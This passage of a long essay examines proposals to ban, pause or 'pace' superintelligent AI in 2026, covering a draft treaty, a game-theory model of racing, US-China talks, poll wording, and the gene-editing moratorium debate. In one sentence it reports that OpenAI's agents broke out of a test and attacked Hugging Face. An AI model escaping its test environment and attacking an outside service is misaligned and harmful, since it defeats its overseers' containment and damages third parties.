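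But these conditions appear only in the accompanying explanation. The articles that states would sign have "unlimited duration" and contain no exit condition. A conference would review the treaty every three years, and the Council could raise the compute limits without an amendment, but Article I would still forbid superintelligence itself. Removing that article would require the consent of both the United States and China. A state that signed would therefore be legally accepting a ban. The drafters could make it a moratorium by moving the conditions into the articles and naming someone to judge whether they have been met.

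The prohibition would bind governments as well as companies. The draft starts from the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* also rejects the idea of a state project replacing the private ones.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign soon, so they describe a possible path in six stages. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. They would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The full treaty would follow in the fourth, and the fifth would be for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. The last stage is the "safe implementation" of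 superintelligence. Stephen Fry and others who want no superintelligence at all would presumably reject that stage.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Critics often say that no state would keep to a moratorium, because each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

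In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. Both states lose *C* if there is a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. But racing is faster. If the two states are equally matched and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time.

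When *C* is 5, the lone racer's expected payoff is therefore 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08. The same formula gives the other payoffs.

| What the two states do | Payoff if *C* = 1 | If *C* = 5 | If *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| This state pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
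| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

If a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. At *C* = 5, each does best by copying its rival, so a mutual pause is stable if each trusts the other to keep it. At *C* = 10, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. The best choice changes at about *C* = 1.6 and again at about *C* = 8.9.

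A large lead can give the two states different best choices. If one state would win nine times in ten when both raced, and *C* is 2, the leader does best to pause whatever the other state does, while the state behind does best to race. A smaller prize for winning, or more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

Much depends on what counts as a pause. In the model, two states that pause still compete, but more slowly and with no risk of catastrophe, until one wins. This is closer to a perfect safety requirement than to a halt. Suppose instead that a pausing state stops completely. A state that cheats then has no competitor and is sure to win the race. If each state values a world without superintelligence at 0.50, a mutual halt is stable only if *C* is above about 2.3. A state never gains by halting alone, however high *C* is, because its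 rival's racing carries the same 15% risk whether or not the first state halts.

That last result also depends on the assumption that a racing state takes the same risk whether or not the other state is racing too. If it would take more care when racing alone, the other state might find it worthwhile to halt alone. The model also leaves out inspectors and penalties, which would make cheating less attractive, and assumes that both states see the danger alike.

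Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite opinion polls, the 2023 British summit and new AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence is American or British, but a mutual pause would also need China's leaders to put a high value on *C*. They concede that competition still dominates.

### Whether restrictions in one country hand the lead to China

The model separates the claim that stopping alone would harm a state from the claim that stopping together is impossible. Opponents of American restrictions usually argue for the first. In an article that Roussel and colleagues quote, the American Enterprise Institute warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". How well this argument works depends on which rule is proposed.

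The objection that China would go ahead anyway is most convincing against a ban. Scher and colleagues, who want superintelligence forbidden everywhere, estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A narrow ban on superintelligence would not hold American companies back until they came close to the legal definition, but from then on a Chinese lead could grow without limit. Supporters can reply that an uncontrollable system would not benefit whoever builds it. That is a good reason for China to stop too, but it doesn't make Americans safe if China goes ahead.

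Sanders and Casar would respond with diplomacy. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, their bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. This clause sets a goal, but Congress can't make a president conclude a treaty. The domestic ban would apply whatever other countries did. The sponsors could answer the objection more fully by making the ban depend on a matching Chinese law, but China could then block the ban by never passing one.

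ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, objects instead that the bill would prevent medical breakthroughs and savings for families. Those benefits would be lost even if China agreed to the same ban.

The argument that a moratorium would let a rival catch up depends on how long the halt lasts. A state with a six-month lead would keep about half of it after a three-month pause and none after a two-year pause. A government can reduce the risk by making its pause conditional on its rival's, as the United States and Britain did with nuclear tests in 1958. The rival might still secretly prepare to resume, as the Soviet Union did, but new data centres on the scale of the largest existing ones would be hard to hide from satellites.

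Export controls can also slow a rival during a halt. According to congress.wiki's summary, Sanders's data centre bill, S. 4214, would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China and allows only some, such as Nvidia's H200, under licence. The bill would therefore give the United States less new leverage over China than over allies such as Britain or Japan, which could lose much more.

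The argument is weakest against a safety requirement. Foreign companies also have to meet it to sell in the country, so it need not put domestic companies at a disadvantage in their own market. A rule that applies only at release also leaves a company free to train its next model, and the government free to use that model for defence. Requiring tests before training causes more delay. If nobody can meet the standard, the requirement works like a ban and the argument becomes strong again.

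### Governments in late 2026

In early September 2026, all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new regulatory bodies specifically for AI, according to Forkast. Less than three weeks later, several of the same governments signed a text that favored the opposite approach.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland on September 21, 2026, calls for companies to test models before deployment and admit independent evaluators. It also calls for governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and for UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Australia,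 Canada and Germany.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency can inspect because states have signed agreements that let it in. The call is a political declaration in favour of common standards. It is not binding and sets no thresholds, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It proposes neither a ban nor a moratorium, so a signatory could let its companies train any model without contradicting it.

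The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted every country to act immediately by licensing AI systems before development and release, halting recursive self-improvement, and barring companies that don't comply from its market. A country can do all of this without waiting for a treaty, and if its market is large enough, it could put pressure on foreign developers too.

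Despite its refusal, the United States remains open to talks with China. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, but kept chip export controls out of the offer (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, Axios reported that the United States had announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. These steps resemble the early stages that Scher and colleagues describe, although neither government has said it is working towards limits on training.

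Seventeen Democratic senators wanted Trump to go further at that meeting. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they proposed common rules for testing advanced AI and asked him to consider a mutual pause. Seventeen is about a quarter of the 67 votes a treaty would need if every senator voted.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In 2024 the two countries' presidents had publicly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bill recalls in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. The new understanding covers far more decisions but is less formal, since no written statement from the talks mentions it. Other governments therefore can't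 tell which decisions the two leaders meant, or what would count as breaking the agreement. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

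## How the choice of word affects the debate

Most people know a bill or treaty only by its name and perhaps a sentence of description, so a word like "ban", "pause" or "standards" can affect what they think a proposal would do, whether they support it, and what they argue about. There are many anecdotes about misunderstandings and some useful polls on support, but much less evidence on how a word changes the argument.

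### What people take a proposal to mean

Mowshowitz considered the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause deeply flawed and declined to sign it, but he was happy at the time that it existed. He now says it was a mistake to be happy about it. He writes that critics have for years used the letter "as a club" against people who warn about advanced AI, claiming that anyone with such worries must have wanted a pause then or must want one now. He says this claim is usually untrue.

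The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* met a similar response. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, although the signatories wanted to prohibit only superintelligence and praised "innovative AI tools" before making that demand. He used the label even though he had said he did not expect human-level AI any time soon.

Greg Casar seems to expect people to misread his bill with Sanders as a ban on AI in general. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," he told reporters at its launch, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A week earlier he had stressed that he was not calling for a halt to all AI development, as MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports. Worries about ChatGPT may not be entirely wrong, though, because the bill's list of precursor characteristics could cover models already on sale.

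Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 for a treaty to ban superintelligence. A critic replied in the same magazine, in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, that "hampering AI development" could deprive people of vaccines and of protection against asteroids. Yet the critic wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. A strict approval rule would also stop superintelligence at first, so the two writers are closer on policy than their headlines suggest. But they disagree widely about the danger, and the critic would probably have objected to Miotti's treaty whatever it was called.

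All these examples come from people with a stake in the argument. Mowshowitz doesn't count how often critics misused the 2023 letter, and opponents can caricature a proposal whatever its supporters call it. A reporter's mistake is better evidence in one respect, because the reporter has no obvious motive. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for "pacing", by which they meant going more slowly, not stopping. Roll Call then began its article on the Sanders–Casar bill by mentioning "industry and government calls for a pause".

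### Who is willing to support it

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter of March 2023. Two months later, all three signed a statement that proposed no rules. It was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority".

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei then used the same word in an essay on September 12. He proposed that every company admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies agree on common standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that democracies try to coordinate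 with authoritarian governments, according to Alaska Native News' *‘Hit the Brakes’*. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) quotes Musk's endorsement, "Dario is right."

"Pace" is an easy word for a chief executive to endorse because it implies that development will continue. It specifies neither a speed nor a date, so rivals can agree on it while imagining quite different slowdowns. It also spread beyond the industry. Four days after the essay, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that if developers think it is time to slow down, Europe should think so too, according to Il Foglio's *With AI, slowing down can be harmful* (2026).

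The growth in support between 2023 and 2026 is weak evidence of how much the milder word contributed, because much else had changed. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned over the risk of extinction. Amodei cited the attack and the growing speed of AI progress as his reasons, and he was asking for something different from a six-month halt. Musk had also signed the pause letter, so the milder word was not needed to win his support.

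The word "pace" did not reassure everyone either. MeriTalk reports that President Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and said that restrictions would benefit China. Sacks and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw the appeal as a ploy by companies that already lead the industry. Meanwhile, some employees of AI companies were willing to endorse a bill with "Ban" in its title. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, told the Associated Press that a ban on superintelligence would be good "for the foreseeable future", which sounds more like a moratorium. Sanders summed up the bill as "slow it down" in the same article, published in the Los Angeles Times.

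Miotti thinks "pace" describes a different policy from a ban, and the wrong one. In his LBC article, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing the path to superintelligence does nothing about the threat of extinction, because the dangerous system still arrives. He also argues that "pacing" would slow all AI, whereas the draft bill that ControlAI has shared with congressional offices would prohibit one kind and let work for defence and economic competitiveness continue.

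Miotti's first reason assumes that nobody uses the extra time to learn how to control superintelligence. Amodei wants to slow down largely to gain that time, so they disagree about what research could achieve, and changing the word would not settle that. Miotti's second reason is better. Someone who wants new medicines but fears superintelligence has good reason to prefer a narrow prohibition to a general slowdown, provided that drafters can define superintelligence well enough. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament, from both houses, have urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support such a prohibition, The Jakarta Post reports. Miotti uses "ban" and "prohibit" interchangeably in the LBC article, and he evidently cares about the contrast between those words and "pace".

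### Which question gets the attention

A proposal to ban something leads people to ask whether it is dangerous enough to forbid. A proposed pause leads them to ask how long it would last and who would catch up in the meantime, and a proposed safety standard leads them to ask which tests to use and who should run them.

In some of the main debates, the arguments varied with the term used. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute defended its proposed six-month pause by arguing that it was too short for foreign rivals to catch up. Tegmark and Ball first debated a prohibition, arguing about definitions and the chance of a takeover. After Tegmark proposed an "FDA for AI", they argued much more about what a regulator could test.

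Amodei's September essay used a word that avoids the question of danger, but Trump and Representative Ro Khanna both raised it in response. Amodei's proposals were about speed and evaluators, yet Trump answered by denying the danger. Khanna, a Democrat who wanted stronger measures, asked Amodei to say whether he agreed with Coxon that AI could wipe out humanity, and called on lawmakers to "stop, ban, self-improving AI".

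This is the weakest evidence because it comes from a few debates in which the speakers chose both their words and their subjects. A word may have led to a question, or speakers may have chosen the word because they were already interested in the question.

### What the polls show

The figures that campaigners quote most often come from a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The pollsters first described "superhuman AI" and told respondents that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible".

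The pollster's full report, Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives a fuller breakdown. The 64% includes the 30% of respondents who chose "never", so only about 34% took the conditional position. Another 16% accepted development through normal business or as fast as possible, and the pollsters classed a further 16% as ambiguous. Comparing 64% with 5% therefore leaves out almost a third of the sample. When Tegmark says in Hardin's announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", he counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including people who were unsure, as an opponent of a race.

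When the same respondents judged several policies one at a time, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe. At least 37% must have supported both, so many people do not see regulation and a pause as alternatives.

Other polls have found similar support for a halt, whatever the pollster called it. YouGov (2023) asked about a pause soon after the open letter, and mentioned in the question that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported on a poll about "regulation" that would amount to a ban. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a pause with an exit condition, and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of a question about a "ban".

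| Poll | Sample | What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 3, 2023 | 20,810 US adults | "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" | 69% |
| AI Policy Institute, in Vox, early September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Regulation that aims to "actively prevent" superintelligence | 63% |
| Verasight, July 30–August 4, 2025 | 1,509 US adults | A "temporary pause" on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% |
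| Future of Life Institute, September 29–October 5, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | A "ban" on systems more powerful than today's "for the time being", rather than no regulation | 63% |

None of these questions offered a milder restriction as the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute did so in June 2026, support for a ban fell to 21%, and 66% of the same voters preferred "regulatory guardrails". *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) explains that a parallel question on local data centres isolates the effect of the alternative. A ban on them, described in identical words both times, won 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38%, or 19 points less, when the alternative was data centres with guardrails.

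The institute's "ban" is a conditional prohibition, because it ends once research proves that more powerful systems would be safe. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", so at least 61% of the sample must have agreed with that statement without choosing the ban over guardrails. The word "ban" may have put some of them off, but the two questions also covered different systems, and people tend to agree with a statement more readily than they choose it over an alternative. AI Impacts describes the institute as a "pro-caution advocacy organization", which is a reason to read its questions carefully, though this result favours the milder policy.

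*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports another survey, which asked the same people about both regulating and banning AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can feel. It found that 66% of the public agreed with immediate regulation and 31% with outright bans. This 35-point gap is not an effect of the label, because regulation and a ban are different rules, and people can sensibly prefer one to the other. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found that people who trusted the government more, or who saw more risk in AI, tended to favour both slowing AI and banning advanced systems.

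Poll results on stopping AI also vary widely with the words that follow "stop". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* poll of 2,051 US adults from September 16 to 18, 2026, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Later that month, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". The words "powerful" and "until" probably account for much of the difference. Another 47% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to slow down, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted a faster one, according to El Balad's *استطلاع*. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

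An AP-NORC poll from October 2026, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing "too fast". This 64% is unrelated to the Future of Life Institute's figure. The question was about speed, not about any rule, so someone could answer "too fast" and still oppose every AI bill in Congress.

To measure the effect of a label, a pollster would have to split a sample at random and describe the same rule to both halves, calling it a ban in one and a pause in the other. None of these polls did that. The closest is a YouGov experiment from April 2023, which varied the introduction to a question about a six-month pause but used the word "pause" with all three groups. Support was 58% with no introduction, 61% with an argument for the pause, and 60% with arguments on both sides, so the arguments made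 almost no difference.

Even a perfect experiment would show only how people respond to an unfamiliar question. Rethink Priorities, which ran a similar survey on a pause, warned that answers on such a complicated subject might be "pseudo-opinions" that respondents form on the spot. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, secondraven repeated an earlier poll with 500 US adults, interviewed them about their answers, and found that they were not evaluating the same "AI". Small differences between polls are therefore weak evidence of what voters would think after a long campaign over a real bill.

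### A moratorium on regulators

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters and opponents both called the provision the "AI moratorium". The name was accurate because the prohibition had an end date, but the provision would have restrained state governments and left AI companies freer. The Senate removed it from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1.

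A headline that says a politician "opposes an AI moratorium" can mean nearly opposite things, because the moratorium could be on AI development or on state laws that regulate AI. Amodei opposed the proposed 2025 moratorium on state laws because it would have blocked regulation, and he also opposes a general pause on AI development. Someone who wants a moratorium on superintelligence may well have opposed the one on state laws for the same reason as Amodei.

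In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute avoided the word and asked what states should be allowed to do. Half of the voters would let states regulate AI until Congress acts, another 20% would let them set their own rules, and 16% would bar them from regulating it.

### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

On September 22, 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said, according to Common Dreams. The next day, Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence.

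The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", so a call to "ban superintelligence" sounds like a call to ban all AI, the misreading Casar had been trying to prevent. The space distinguishes the two terms in print but not in speech. The confusion can also hurt Trump. Casar replied that the president wanted to encourage superintelligence while experts were warning that it could kill countless people, although Trump apparently meant AI in general.

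Journalists now have to explain which meaning of "superintelligence" they intend. Scripps News did so in its report on the bill. When Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* added that he was not using the word as Trump does, to mean AI. These clarifications show that writers expect confusion, but not how many readers are confused. Pollsters who ask about "superintelligence" without defining it face the same ambiguity.

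The new term has had little legal effect. The executive order that told agencies to use it did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. A ban with its own definition would cover the same systems whatever the White House calls them.

### Heritable gene editing, 2015 to 2019

Biologists have had a similar dispute over the word "moratorium". Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique in patients until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. They did not call this position a moratorium. Their conditions closely resemble those in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

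Three years later He Jiankui, a researcher in China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 colleagues responded in *Nature* with *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. They immediately had to explain that "we do not mean a permanent ban". They proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, in which no country would allow the procedure. After that, each country could permit particular uses if it gave public notice, justified the decision and had broad support at home.

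The explanation didn't persuade everyone. Jennifer Doudna, who helped invent the CRISPR editing method, preferred strict regulation that would rule out any use until scientists and society had resolved the open issues. She took "moratorium" to mean a halt of indefinite length with no path to responsible use, although Lander and colleagues had described both a period and a path. David Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit, also avoided the word because he associated it with rigid rules. Paul Berg, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA with Baltimore, supported the moratorium proposed in 2019.

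Both sides opposed any clinical use of heritable editing for the time being, but they disagreed over the word "moratorium" and over how firmly to commit themselves for later. Supporters of a moratorium could point out that the gentler wording of 2015 had not stopped He Jiankui. But Chinese guidelines already forbade his experiment, so a stronger word might not have stopped him either. At another summit in 2023, the organisers still considered heritable editing unacceptable "at this time", again without calling their position a moratorium.

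The comparison with AI has limits. Doudna and Baltimore were experts who could read a short article in Nature for themselves, so ignorance of the proposal cannot explain their refusal. Most voters will know much less about an AI bill, so its label will probably matter more to them.

### Once there is a text

One could reply that the label stops mattering once somebody writes the law, because a company's lawyers will look up the definitions, the exit condition and the penalties whatever the title. Sanders's data centre "moratorium" would work much like a ban, and the AI Policy Institute's "ban" would work like a moratorium. On this view, people should spend their time on drafting instead of arguing over the word.

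For companies that have to obey the law, a bill's text mostly matters more than its name. The name may matter more in the politics of passing it, because the text takes effect only if the bill gets enough votes, and most voters will still know the bill by its name. The Sanders–Casar bill contains a permanent ban, a pause and a system of approval, but only "Ban" is in the title. In The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Representative Ansari asks for "a pause on advanced AI development", regulation and a ban in a single sentence. Her description is more accurate than the bill's title, but it is too long for most headlines.

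The choice of word can also matter in court. American judges may consult a statute's title and headings when its text is ambiguous, but these cannot override a clear provision. Suppose the new AI department remained short of staff for ten years and a company sued to end the pause. The company could argue that Congress chose a word that implies something temporary. The government would answer that the law states plainly when the pause ends, and would probably win. The company's argument would be much stronger if the drafters had left the exit condition vague.
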